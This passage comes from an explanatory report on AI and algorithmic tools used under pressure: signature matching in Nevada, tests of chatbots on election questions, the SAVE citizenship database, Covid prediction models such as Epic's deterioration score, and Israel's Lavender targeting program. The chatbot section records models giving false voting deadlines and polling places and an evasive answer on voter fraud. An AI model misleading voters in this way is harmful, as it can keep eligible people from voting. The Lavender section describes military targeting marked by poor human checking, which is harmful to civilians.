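None of these rulings gives an error rate for the software. The county's staff tested it by matching signatures by hand, and repeated the tests after the June primary, but the findings include no results beyond the choice of 40. To estimate how often the software wrongly accepted a signature, the county could have had trained staff re-examine a random sample of those it accepted. It could also have added deliberate imitations to the signatures being checked.

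Washoe County, which did not use Agilis in that election, at first rejected 1.53 percent of its postal ballots for mismatched signatures, and Clark County rejected 1.51 percent. If Clark County's software had been accepting many signatures that people would have rejected, its rate would probably have been clearly lower. This is only weak evidence, because the two counties had different voters and staff, and the staff may have made mistakes too.

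The staff initially rejected 6,864 ballots, and 5,506 of those voters came forward and fixed the problem. By this measure, at least 80 percent of the alerts were false, even though a former FBI agent had trained the county's permanent staff and at least two people had agreed on each rejection. Forged signatures are rare, and people sign their names differently from one day to the next, so most mismatches will be innocent. The final 1,358 rejections were 0.30 percent of postal ballots, up from 0.13 percent in 2016, and probably include some genuine voters who missed the notice or did not reply.

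A wrongful rejection takes a vote from a particular person, who can find out and do something about it. A wrongful acceptance may harm someone whose ballot another person stole, or it may harm the whole electorate by making each vote count for very slightly less. Most of these people will never know. A wrongful acceptance is also hard to undo, because staff separate the ballot from its envelope and don't keep the two in matching order. This was the error the software could make, and it was also the harder one to challenge in court, because a general worry about diluted votes did not give the plaintiffs standing.

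It is not plausible that wrongful acceptances changed the result in Nevada, which Joe Biden won by 33,596 votes. For the software to have produced that margin, about a quarter of the signatures it accepted would have had to be false, and all of those ballots would have had to be for Biden. Wrongful acceptances might change the result of a close county race, and an actual error rate would help in judging that risk.

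Clark County was still using Agilis in October 2024, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How many mail ballots make it through the signature verification machine?* (2024). The county still had a use for the machine because Nevadans continued to vote by mail. It had also had four years to measure the software's mistakes without the pressure of a pandemic.

### Chatbots in the 2024 election

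Companies were already selling chatbots when the 2024 campaign began, and had not released them because of an election. Voters could ask them where and how to vote. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news organisation Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, tested how well the chatbots answered such questions.

Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes how the project brought together more than 40 election officials and other experts in January 2024 to put 26 questions to five leading models. Software sent each question to all five models at once, and teams voted on whether each answer was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased. A majority of the raters judged 51 percent of the 130 answers inaccurate, 40 percent harmful and 38 percent incomplete. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most accurate by a wide margin. Anthropic's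 Claude was wrong nearly half the time, and Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral were wrong more than 60 percent of the time.

Some of the errors could have kept people from voting. All five models gave inaccurate instructions for registering in Nevada, and four gave a deadline weeks before the election, although the state has allowed registration on election day since 2019. When the testers asked where to vote in one mostly Black neighbourhood of Philadelphia, Gemini answered that no voting precinct had that postcode, and every rater called the answer harmful.

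The figures are rough, because the sample was small and entirely in English, as Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* explains, and the raters did not always agree about what counted as harmful. The testers also used developer interfaces rather than the chatbots' own websites. Meta called the results "meaningless" for that reason, and said that its public chatbot mostly sent people to official sources when asked the same questions. This is a fair reason not to treat 51 percent as the error rate for ordinary users, but they could also reach Llama 2 outside Meta's own chatbot, through public services such as Poe.

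Companies have long since replaced all five models, so the numbers are weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026, but the causes of the errors may persist. Polling places change between elections, and a model that answers from its training data can easily give an old address. GPT-4 handled these questions best because it declined to name a polling place and linked to the local election office instead. All five models answered only one question to everyone's satisfaction, about claims that the 2020 election was stolen, and Proof News suspected that the companies had prepared for that question.

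Google had already announced in December 2023 that it would "restrict the types of election-related queries" that its chatbot, then called Bard, and its AI search summaries would answer. This was a sensible response to an approaching election. Google knew when people would start asking about polling places, it knew that its models made mistakes, and voters who got no answer from the chatbot could look up an official website in seconds. Clark County's registrar, by contrast, thought he had no other way to finish the count on time.

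Other companies were less strict. OpenAI promised in January 2024 to send people with questions about voting procedures to the official information site CanIVote.org, but none of the GPT-4 answers in the test mentioned it. In February, Anthropic began a trial of a pop-up that sent users to a non-partisan voting site because, it said, it did not retrain its model often enough to provide up-to-date election information. The pop-up did not appear in products that other developers built on Claude. Google's restriction seems to have had a similar gap. When the testers used Gemini through the developers' interface a month after the announcement, it readily listed polling places, most of them wrong.

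Refusing to answer can also be harmful. At the end of 2023, two European groups found a "systemic problem" of errors in what Microsoft's Copilot said about Swiss and German elections, and they also complained of evasive answers, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. When the American testers asked Claude about voter fraud in Georgia, it replied that reasonable people could disagree. The raters considered this extremely harmful because official reviews had upheld the result. A link to a reliable source is much better than a vague answer. Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024), who reported on the test, recommended that voters rely on official election websites and offices, which remained the most reliable source.

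Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, had no such restriction. After Biden withdrew from the race on 21 July 2024, it told users that the deadline for changing the candidates on the ballot had passed in nine states, when all nine still allowed changes. The error stayed up for more than a week and spread to other platforms. In early August the secretaries of state of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington asked Musk in an open letter to correct it, and X then had Grok direct people to the government site Vote.gov before answering questions about the election. Grok's mistake came three months before polling day and concerned something that voters did not have to act on themselves. A false registration deadline in the last week would have done far more damage, and a letter would have been too slow to repair it.

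### The citizenship check on voter rolls

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) programme, run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses database matching, not machine learning. It looks up a person's details in government records and reports whether the records show that the person is a citizen. For most of its history, officials used it mainly to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits.

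After Trump returned to office in 2025, DHS pooled confidential data from across the federal government so that states could check the citizenship of whole voter rolls at once. Trump has long claimed, falsely, that millions of noncitizens are registered to vote. An investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, quoted in beSpacific's *A Federal Tool to Check Voter Citizenship Keeps Making Mistakes*, found that DHS rushed the new version of its citizenship-checking tool into use while still adding data. States made some 60 million voter queries between January 2025 and April 2026, according to a government count cited in *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges* (Hutzler, 2026).

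The errors mostly affect people born abroad. After an immigrant becomes a citizen, an old record may still list them as a noncitizen. Tens of thousands of people become American citizens every month, so records constantly go out of date, and a tool that checks an outdated one will flag a lawful voter.

In Travis County, Texas, SAVE flagged 97 people on the rolls, but the state's Department of Public Safety had already verified the citizenship of 65 of them, according to The Washington Times (2026). The county asked DHS to stop, and called the error rate "wholly unacceptable" when people could be excluded from the rolls as a result. Checking the list against state records would have removed about two thirds of the names before anyone wrote to a voter.

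A broader report, published on 7 December 2026, found that 22 percent of the people SAVE had flagged were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). That share of false alerts is far lower than the 93 percent at the Cardiff football final, but a false alert from SAVE can keep a citizen from voting, while those in Cardiff usually took up a few seconds of an operator's time. ProPublica's *SAVE Tool Keeps Mistakenly Flagging Voters as Noncitizens, Sparking Confusion for States* (2026) reports that Missouri state officials told local clerks to bar flagged voters temporarily, and that hundreds of those voters turned out to be citizens.

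The government's main defence is that a SAVE result only begins an inquiry. The agency within DHS that runs the tool tells states to check further and to let flagged people contest the result before removing anyone. On that view, a list that is wrong about one person in five is still useful for deciding whom to ask. SAVE does find real mistakes. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found voters whom election staff had registered even though they had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens.

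This would be a good defence if every state followed the advice, but Missouri acted on the flags first and corrected the errors later. Critics also point out that the procedure makes voters prove their eligibility, and that someone who misses a letter may be removed from the rolls without knowing it. Singh (2026) warns in *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program*, an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, that politicians may also present unchecked flags as proof of fraud.

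Some opponents allege that the errors are deliberate. *Is the federal SAVE tool booting naturalized citizens from voter rolls?* (Putterman, 2026) examined a post in which Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Democratic congresswoman, wrote that DHS was pushing states to ban naturalised citizens by "falsely labeling them as illegal". Out-of-date records would produce the same pattern by accident, so the documented errors do not show intent. DHS did, however, keep promoting the tool after the problem was public. *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the department was still urging states to use SAVE in July 2026, when some state officials had already reported faulty data.

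The midterms gave the project a deadline, but DHS had well over a year before them, enough to finish loading the data and try the tool in a few counties. Much of the rush seems to have come from political pressure rather than the election date. In March 2026, a Justice Department official gave federal prosecutors in Minnesota a few hours to report on their search for noncitizen voters (Fifield 2026, ProPublica). Investigators there had subpoenaed records on about 130 people and referred one for prosecution. Some of those leads may have come from sources other than SAVE, but the result hardly suggests an emergency that justified skipping a trial run.

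### Time to put an error right

Paper records give good protection against software that miscounts votes. Clark County's machines for in-person voting print each voter's choices for the voter to check, and won't run without a printer attached. A federal test laboratory and the Nevada Gaming Control Board had certified the machines, and the county audits them against the paper records after each election. For Agilis, Russell's findings mention only the county's own tests. An audit against paper would not reveal an envelope that Agilis had wrongly accepted, because the ballot inside is a paper ballot like any other. Paper records also don't help someone who stays at home because of a chatbot's answer.

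The courts heard the losing side's case too quickly for any serious study of the software. Republican electors formally challenged Nevada's result on 17 November 2020, the last day the law allowed. Judge Russell shortened the notice for taking testimony from seven days to 48 hours. He received the evidence on 2 December, heard argument on the 3rd and issued a 34-page order on the 4th. The Nevada Supreme Court then asked for further written arguments by 7 p.m. on 8 December and upheld the order the same day. That was enough time to establish that the challengers had no good evidence of fraud, but measuring the software's error rate would have required an independent test, which the county or the state could have run before the election.

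With SAVE, the courts' timing was worse for voters. Federal law bars states from systematically purging their rolls in the last 90 days before a federal election, so that people have time to notice a mistake. In 2026 that period began in early August. Courts have disagreed about whether the rule protects people suspected of not being citizens. In late September, about six weeks before the midterms, the Supreme Court let the use of SAVE go ahead. Verified Voting's *Election Security Expert Condemns Supreme Court Decision Reviving Faulty Voter Database* (2026) criticised both the timing and the substance of the decision. The report that put the share of false alerts at 22 percent came out almost five weeks after polling day (Stella, *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*, 2026).

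A citizen who learned at the polling station that their name was no longer on the roll could still ask for a provisional ballot, which officials set aside and count only if they confirm that the person was entitled to vote. Someone who became a citizen decades ago may have to find their naturalisation certificate within a few days.

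## Prediction models in hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic

During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers published hundreds of models that they said could detect the disease or predict which patients would get worse. Reviewers found serious problems with nearly all of them, and few were used on hospital wards. Many American hospitals instead used an older risk score from Epic, an electronic health records company, although nobody had published an independent test of it. The score turned out to rank patients by risk fairly well, but most of its alerts on ordinary wards were wrong.

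Unlike an Olympics, a pandemic has no scheduled end. A test that finishes after an Olympics is too late to protect anyone there, but a hospital that started a three-month test of a prediction model in March 2020 would have had the results in time for the next wave of patients. Doctors could not know that in March, when some expected to run out of beds within weeks.

### Hundreds of models in a year

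Most of the new models were either diagnostic or prognostic. Diagnostic models estimated whether a patient had Covid-19, often from a chest X-ray or CT scan, which was attractive where laboratory tests were scarce. Prognostic models used data such as age, breathing rate and blood test results to estimate whether a patient would die or need intensive care. Doctors could use these estimates to decide whom to send home and whom to watch closely.

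By 7 April 2020, less than four weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues had found 66 covid-19 prediction models (*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, 2020). Of these, 47 were diagnostic, including 34 that read medical images, and 16 were prognostic. The other three estimated the general public's risk of hospital admission. The reviewers rated every model at high or unclear *risk of bias*, meaning that flaws in a study may have made its model look better than it was, and recommended none of them for use.

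The reviewers kept updating their work, which described 784 candidate models by February 2021, according to Damen, Arshi and colleagues (2024) in *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission in patients with COVID-19*. Most of the prognostic models still had a high risk of bias.

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2020), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed only models that used chest images. They read 319 papers in full, and only 61 passed a basic quality check. Many of the others did not explain how the final model was chosen. The reviewers found no model of potential clinical use among the 61.

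### Why high scores meant so little

Developers often summarized a model's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who later gets worse than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. Several early Covid models had AUROCs above 0.95, which would be excellent if it held up on new patients.

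Developers trained many of the models on data from very few patients. One model in the April 2020 review predicted severe disease in children from two blood measurements. Its developers had data on 105 children, only 8 of them severely ill, and tested the model on the same 105, where it got a perfect score. With so few cases, a model can fit chance patterns in its data, a problem known as *overfitting*, and a test on the same children can't reveal this.

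Haste also led some developers to leave out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended, because nobody knew yet whether they would recover. This removed many of the long, uncertain cases and kept the patients who had quickly died or gone home. Those two groups are probably easier to tell apart.

The comparison patients were often unsuitable too. One scan-reading model scored 0.996 when tested on Chinese patients with Covid-19 and American patients without it. A program that could only distinguish a Chinese hospital's scans from an American one's might have scored as well. Roberts and colleagues found papers that compared adults who had Covid-19 with children who did not, so a model could score well by telling adults from children.

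DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) showed how a model can learn such clues in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They copied the approach of several well-known X-ray models. For patients with Covid-19, they used 408 images that other researchers had collected from scientific papers and websites. The images of people without it came from a single American hospital. A model could therefore use any difference between the two collections, however trivial, to tell who had the disease.

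The models did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. To find out why, the researchers mapped which parts of each image affected the prediction. The models were often influenced by the lungs, but also by the edges of the image and the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body. When the researchers swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of Covid-19 changed in the direction they expected. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top of the image raised the odds.

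The usual protection against this is *external validation*, which means testing a model on people or places other than those it learned from. Of the 61 papers that Roberts and colleagues assessed, 47 reported only internal tests. Thirteen claimed external validation, but for one of these, its authors had unknowingly tested the model on its own training data.

Even an external test can miss a model's reliance on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that sick and healthy people were positioned differently for their X-rays in both of the collections they studied, so a model that relied on positioning would still make some correct predictions at the new hospitals. To find this kind of fault, someone has to check which features of the image the model uses.

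A model at high risk of bias can still be useful. A Chinese team built one from only 296 patients, 19 of whom died, using just age, high blood pressure and heart disease. Damen and colleagues rated its analysis at high risk of bias, yet the model scored 0.76 on data from poorer countries. It scored 0.77 in a larger test by de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*. Those scores are respectable for a model that uses three facts a doctor can get by asking, but a doctor may not need software to recognise that an old patient with heart disease is in danger.

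The larger test evaluated eight of the most promising models for predicting death, using data on 46,914 patients in 18 countries. The models' average scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. The 4C Mortality Score, developed with data from 260 British hospitals, performed best. But about 29 percent fewer patients died than it predicted, perhaps partly because treatment had improved.

AUROC does not reveal that kind of error, because it measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. In nine poorer countries, another Chinese model ranked patients very well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but more than four times as many of them died as it had predicted. Doctors could reasonably have used it to decide whom to see first, but sending patients home because their predicted risk was below 2 percent would have been dangerous.

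### From papers to patients

The published models were weak, but they did less harm than they might have because hospitals hardly used them. Reuter's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* reports on a MedCity News survey of 80 American hospitals, conducted between January and April 2021. Only 26 replied, and 12 of those had used machine learning or automated decision systems in their pandemic response. With so few replies, the survey can't establish how common these tools were, but it does show what hospitals used them for.

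While tests were scarce, Cleveland Clinic trained a model on data from more than 11,000 patients to predict who would test positive. It later used a similar calculator to decide which infected people at home would get daily calls from nurses. Stanford built a tool to predict which patients would need a ventilator and tested it on past data from 159 people with Covid-19. Checking it with another hospital group took several months. Stanford had planned to start using the tool in early 2021 but shelved it as cases fell.

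UC San Francisco Health, Duke Health and Dignity Health said they had chosen not to use such models. Duke's Erich Huang worried that a model might become unsuitable within months, because new variants and vaccination kept changing the disease and the people who caught it. These large, well-equipped institutions faced the same pandemic as other hospitals, so the emergency did not force hospitals to adopt untested AI.

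### Michigan and the Epic score

The Epic Deterioration Index scores every hospital patient from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. It uses age, vital signs, nurses' assessments and laboratory results, all of which Epic's record system already holds. A high score means the patient is more likely to die or need urgent care soon. Epic developed the index with data collected from three healthcare organisations between 2012 and 2016, and has kept its exact formula secret.

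The index was easier to adopt than a new model because hospitals with Epic's records could simply turn it on. On 22 April 2020, Epic promoted it for Covid-19 in *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients*, which quoted a doctor who said that it was "helping save lives". Two days later, KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020) summarised a report that dozens of hospitals were using the index before anyone had proved that it worked on Covid patients. Doctors said they could not wait for validation that might take months or years. Epic also announced that 21 organisations were using the index for more than 16,000 Covid patients, and cited a study from six health systems as evidence that it worked.

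In March 2020, Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, forecast that even in the best case it would have three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold. It prepared a field hospital at an indoor running track, and staff needed a way to decide which patients were stable enough to go there. Two weeks before the planned opening, they chose the Epic score as the best tool available, according to Reuters.

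In *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19*, Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 392 hospital stays between 9 March and 20 May 2020. The computers had been calculating scores since 2018, but the doctors treating these patients did not see them, so the scores could not influence care. About a quarter of the patients died or needed intensive care or a ventilator.

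The AUROC was 0.79, and the predictions did not differ by race or sex. The researchers then chose a score of 68.8 as the threshold for high risk. About 55 patients reached it, and about 40 of them got worse, typically a day later. That is a very good record for an alert, but more than 60 other patients got worse without ever reaching the threshold. The researchers also chose the threshold after looking at results from these same patients, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.

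For the field hospital, the team needed to know whether patients with low scores were safe. They found a threshold below which 90 percent of patients would not need intensive care. "Is that enough to make a decision on? We didn't think so," Karandeep Singh, who led the study, told Reuter. With that threshold, one in ten patients in the field hospital might have needed intensive care. Singh's team would still have considered using the score if the hospital had been overwhelmed, but the expected surge of patients never came.

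This was a sensible way to adopt an unproven tool. Michigan kept it ready for the worst case while collecting evidence of how far to trust it. The researchers gathered the data in about ten weeks and sent their paper to a journal in June 2020. The journal didn't publish it until July 2021, so other hospitals had to wait more than a year for the finished article.

### How often the alerts were right

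By August 2025 researchers had published seven studies of the score's accuracy outside Epic, covering almost 543,000 hospital stays. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined them in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* and got an average AUROC of 0.79. Results varied widely between hospitals, from 0.63 in one group of 500 Covid patients to 0.85 at a hospital in the Yale New Haven system.

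Epic's own tests had given an average of 0.80, so the company had described this score accurately. But it had claimed between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, and independent tests of that model averaged 0.65. Without running its own test, a hospital in 2020 could not have known which of the company's advertised figures to believe.

A model with an average AUROC of 0.79 can still produce many false alerts. In the Yale New Haven hospitals, an alert threshold of 41 caught half of the patients who got worse, but only 6 percent of the alerts were correct, so nurses would have had to check about 17 alerts to find one such patient. Raising the threshold to 54 made 14 percent of alerts correct but caught only a quarter of the patients who got worse.

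Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) found even lower percentages in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. They ran the score silently in eight Midwestern hospitals for five months of 2021 and analysed millions of predictions.

| Hospitals | Threshold | Share of alerts that were right | Share of deterioration caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, Covid patients (Singh and colleagues) | 68.8 | 74% | 39% |
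| Yale New Haven (Patel and colleagues) | 41 | 6% | 50% |
| Yale New Haven (Patel and colleagues) | 54 | 14% | 24% |
| Eight Midwestern hospitals (Byrd and colleagues) | 37.4 | 2% | 50% |
| Eight Midwestern hospitals (Byrd and colleagues) | 68.3 | 10% | 8% |

The thresholds in the first and last rows are almost the same, yet 74 percent of the alerts were right in Michigan and 10 percent in the Midwestern study. Much of the difference comes from how common deterioration was and how the researchers counted it. In Michigan, 26 percent of the patients got worse, and an alert counted as right if the patient got worse at any time before leaving hospital. The Midwestern team judged every 15-minute prediction separately and counted it as right only if the patient got worse within 12 hours, which happened after 0.7 percent of predictions.

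Both ways of counting are valid. A doctor deciding which patients to worry about this week needs something like Michigan's figure, while a nurse who gets a message every time a score crosses the threshold needs something closer to the Midwestern one. In late 2022, Epic switched to judging each prediction because it decided this better represented what clinicians see, and its reported AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.71.

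The Midwestern hospitals also found that the score missed more cases among American Indian and Alaska Native patients than among white patients, and fewer among Black patients. The Michigan study had found no difference by race, but 84 percent of its patients were Black or white, so it had too few patients from smaller groups to rule out a difference for them.

Byrd and colleagues reviewed patients' records to judge whether better care could have prevented 43 cases of deterioration. They thought 23 were clearly not preventable and another 16 probably not. If so, even a perfect prediction would have changed the outcome for very few of these patients, although it could still have helped staff to have a bed ready.

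### An alert with a plan attached

The same score seems to have helped at Stanford. Earlier in the pandemic, KFF Health News' *Coronavirus tests the value of artificial intelligence in medicine* reported that the hospital was not using AI to manage its Covid inpatients because it had not seen the expected surge. Stanford checked the score on 6,232 of its patients and chose a threshold of 65. At that threshold, about 20 percent of the alerts were correct, and they caught about 20 percent of the cases. Stanford turned on the alerts in one general ward in January 2021 and had added three more wards by October.

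When a patient's score reached 65, the nurse and doctor each got a message telling them to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes. They could then take whatever action they thought best. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) examined what happened to almost 10,000 patients on these wards, whatever their illness, up to November 2022.

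Patients who triggered an alert were sicker than those who didn't, so instead of comparing the two groups directly, the researchers concentrated on the 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of 65, the threshold for an alert. A patient who reaches 64 is much like one who reaches 66, but only the second triggers an alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at 65 is good evidence that the alert caused it. At the threshold, the alert reduced the chance of a cardiac arrest, a transfer to intensive care or an emergency team call by 10.4 percentage points. The researchers found no such drop in data from before the alerts began.

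The true reduction could plausibly have been between about 1 and 20 points, and deaths did not fall significantly. Two of the three outcomes also depend partly on staff decisions. A nurse and doctor who have just met at the bedside may see less need to call the emergency team, whether or not the patient is better. Fewer calls would still save the hospital effort, but that would be a smaller achievement than preventing a crisis.

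The Stanford result shows that hospitals could have been right to want this score in April 2020. But Stanford first tested the score on its own patients and told its staff exactly what to do after an alert, so the result does not show that switching the score on in April 2020 helped anyone. Gallo and colleagues evaluated the software and the meeting together and could not separate their effects. Requiring nurses and doctors to meet to discuss 350 patients picked in some simpler way might have achieved part of the benefit.

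### Tested in silence at Johns Hopkins

Five emergency departments in the Johns Hopkins system used a new model on Covid patients after it had been tested. Their doctors had to decide whether each person with known or suspected Covid-19 should stay in hospital, often before a Covid test result arrived. Hinson, Klein and colleagues (2022) describe the model in *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system*. It estimated whether a patient would need critical care within 24 hours or a hospital bed within 72, and converted these estimates into a risk level from 1 to 10.

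The team built the model from about two thirds of 21,452 past visits and tested it on the rest. It then ran the model during 4,322 new visits without showing doctors its predictions, to compare them with what happened while doctors worked as usual. After that, doctors saw the risk levels during another 11,348 visits, on the screen where they recorded their decision, with a link to an explanation of how the model worked.

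For critical care, the AUROC was 0.91 on past visits and 0.85 both in the silent stage and after launch. The silent stage therefore revealed the drop in accuracy before the model could influence anyone's treatment. A hospital that went straight from testing on old data to using the model in the emergency room would have expected an AUROC of 0.91.

The effect on patients is harder to judge. Deaths within 24 hours among patients at the highest risk levels fell from 6.7 percent in the older data to 2.9 percent once doctors could see the levels, but the team reported no change in total mortality. Doctors had also learned a great deal about treating Covid-19 in the meantime, and the patients arriving at the hospital may have changed. A randomised trial would have controlled for both changes, and at least one American health system planned one during the pandemic. KFF Health News reported that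 doctors for half of its patients would get a model's alerts for four to six weeks.

The Johns Hopkins model had an advantage over many published models because it was designed around when doctors would use it. Emergency doctors often had to make decisions before they knew whether a patient was infected, but many earlier models applied only to people with confirmed infections. In the Johns Hopkins model, an infection result was one of 39 inputs and mattered much less than signs such as breathing rate.

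### The American rules

The United States relaxed its rules for medical devices in two ways during the pandemic. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used *enforcement discretion*, announcing that it would temporarily not enforce certain requirements for certain products. It also issued *emergency use authorisations*, which let people use a product without full approval if the evidence suggested that it might work and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks. The government made these authorisations available for diagnostic tests on 4 February 2020, protective equipment on 2 March and other medical devices on 24 March.

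The public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023. By that November, the relaxed enforcement policies that the FDA had listed for withdrawal were no longer in effect, according to its *COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations for Medical Devices*. The emergency use authorisations remained in force because they depend on a separate legal declaration, so products that relied on them could stay in use without full approval. The FDA advised manufacturers to prepare for the end of that declaration and published transition plans for products covered by the policies and for those covered by the authorisations.

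The authorisations covered products such as ventilators, laboratory tests and wearable patient monitors. Most of the prediction tools in Reuter's survey had not gone through any review. None of the models that hospitals had built themselves had FDA clearance, and neither did most of those they got from outside. The FDA did not require approval for most software that only gives clinicians recommendations about diagnosis or treatment, but it had stricter rules for software that reads medical images. Smithsonian Magazine's *How doctors are using artificial intelligence to battle Covid-19* mentions that the FDA had not yet approved a chest X-ray model that Epic had helped to develop with the University of Minnesota.

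Epic released its deterioration score in 2017, and hospitals were using it before the pandemic although nobody had published a peer-reviewed test of it on any group of patients. This weakens the case for blaming the emergency. Kellie Owens, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told Reuter that hospitals put most models into practice with very little evidence about outcomes "because they are presumed to work". Hospitals found a new and riskier use for the score during the pandemic, but it was already normal for them to buy it untested. These tools had also not come in under emergency permissions, so no permission expired in May 2023 that would have made hospitals reconsider them.

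Patients could do little to fill the gap because most hospitals in the survey did not tell them when a model was used in their care.

### Ethics at the speed of an emergency

In June 2020, a group that included researchers at the University of Cambridge proposed "ethics with urgency", a way to use AI quickly in an emergency without giving up on safety (Tzachor, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020, *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency*). Their summary, *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency*, lists three minimum requirements: developers should quickly think through what might go wrong, they should check that the system behaves as intended, and independent people should oversee it while it is in use. Jess Whittlestone also wanted people with technical expertise at every level of a system's development and use, according to Heaven (2020) in *If AI is going to help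 us in a crisis*.

When vaccines arrived, Stanford used a set of rules, with no machine learning, to decide which staff would get them first. The rules favoured administrators and doctors who were seeing patients remotely, and left out most of the 1,300 junior doctors, many of whom worked on the front line. Checking the list with those doctors in mind would have taken little effort and would probably have revealed the problem. But hospitals could not have predicted without data that Epic's deterioration score would hold up much better than its sepsis model.

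The second requirement was practical even in the worst months. Michigan tested the Epic score on its first wave of patients, and Johns Hopkins added a silent stage to a system it was already building, both without asking doctors to do anything differently. Small hospitals may have lacked the staff for such work, but they could have used larger hospitals' results had they been available sooner. Sharing early figures directly with other hospitals, as researchers were already doing with much of their work on the virus, would have helped more than testing the models faster.

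Independent oversight was the hardest part to provide. Reviewers of published models issued their first warning when the pandemic was only weeks old, but they could assess only what researchers had published, and they had no power over hospitals. The Epic score had no detailed public account for them to review. Outsiders could test its predictions only inside a hospital that already had the software, with the hospital's permission, and without seeing the formula. The three requirements do not specify who should have the authority to inspect a company's product in an emergency or to make hospitals stop using it.

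Tzachor and colleagues also suggested that their safeguards could bring the benefits of AI sooner, because people would trust the technology more. Dozens of hospitals adopted Epic's score without waiting for an independent test, which is evidence against this, but the hospitals that did not adopt it provide some support. Duke doubted whether a model would still work as conditions changed, and continuous checks like those Tzachor and colleagues proposed might have resolved that doubt.

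## Military and identification systems adopted in wartime

In Gaza and Iran, armed forces mostly used AI they already had, but on many more targets than before. In Gaza they also relaxed the rules for checking its results. Ukraine is closer to new adoption, because it began using an American company's face search engine about two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. Much of the evidence on Gaza comes from anonymous officers, and neither the Israeli nor the American military has published how often its targeting software is wrong.

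### How Lavender marked people

The best-known account of AI in the Gaza war is +972 Magazine's ‘Lavender’ (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham. It describes a program that Israeli military intelligence used to find suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

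According to the officers, the military gave Lavender data on known militants, and the program learned what they had in common. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In December 2024 The Washington Post reported that a person's score could rise if they often changed their address or phone number, or shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant. People who have fled their homes also often change their address or phone number. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a possible target, and at its peak the system marked about 37,000 people.

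At first Lavender was only an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and concluded that it had marked 90 percent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the evidence behind each name.

A sample of several hundred is large enough for this purpose, since with 300 people chance would normally shift a result of 90 percent by only three or four points. The staff's criterion, reportedly an affiliation with Hamas, matters more. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed many civilians, while the law of war allows attacks on members of its armed wing and on people taking a direct part in the fighting. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers. If the staff checking the sample used an equally loose definition of a Hamas operative, more than 10 percent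 of the people on the list were civilians.

The threshold also changed. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets they attacked people with lower scores because superiors were shouting for more. Checking people with high scores does not show how many mistakes there are among people with lower scores. B. also said that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence staff.

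Even an error rate of 10 percent would mean 3,700 wrongly marked people on a list of 37,000. Operators in Cardiff had rejected nearly all the wrong matches, but B. said he spent only about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man. This check caught some errors, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks, but it could not detect when Lavender had marked the wrong man. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else.

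### The rules after 7 October

The most detailed evidence on the rules comes from *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At 1 p.m. on the day of the attack, while Israeli troops were still fighting Hamas inside Israel, the military leadership let mid-ranking officers target even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often had to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians. The limit was sometimes five, and rarely ten or more.

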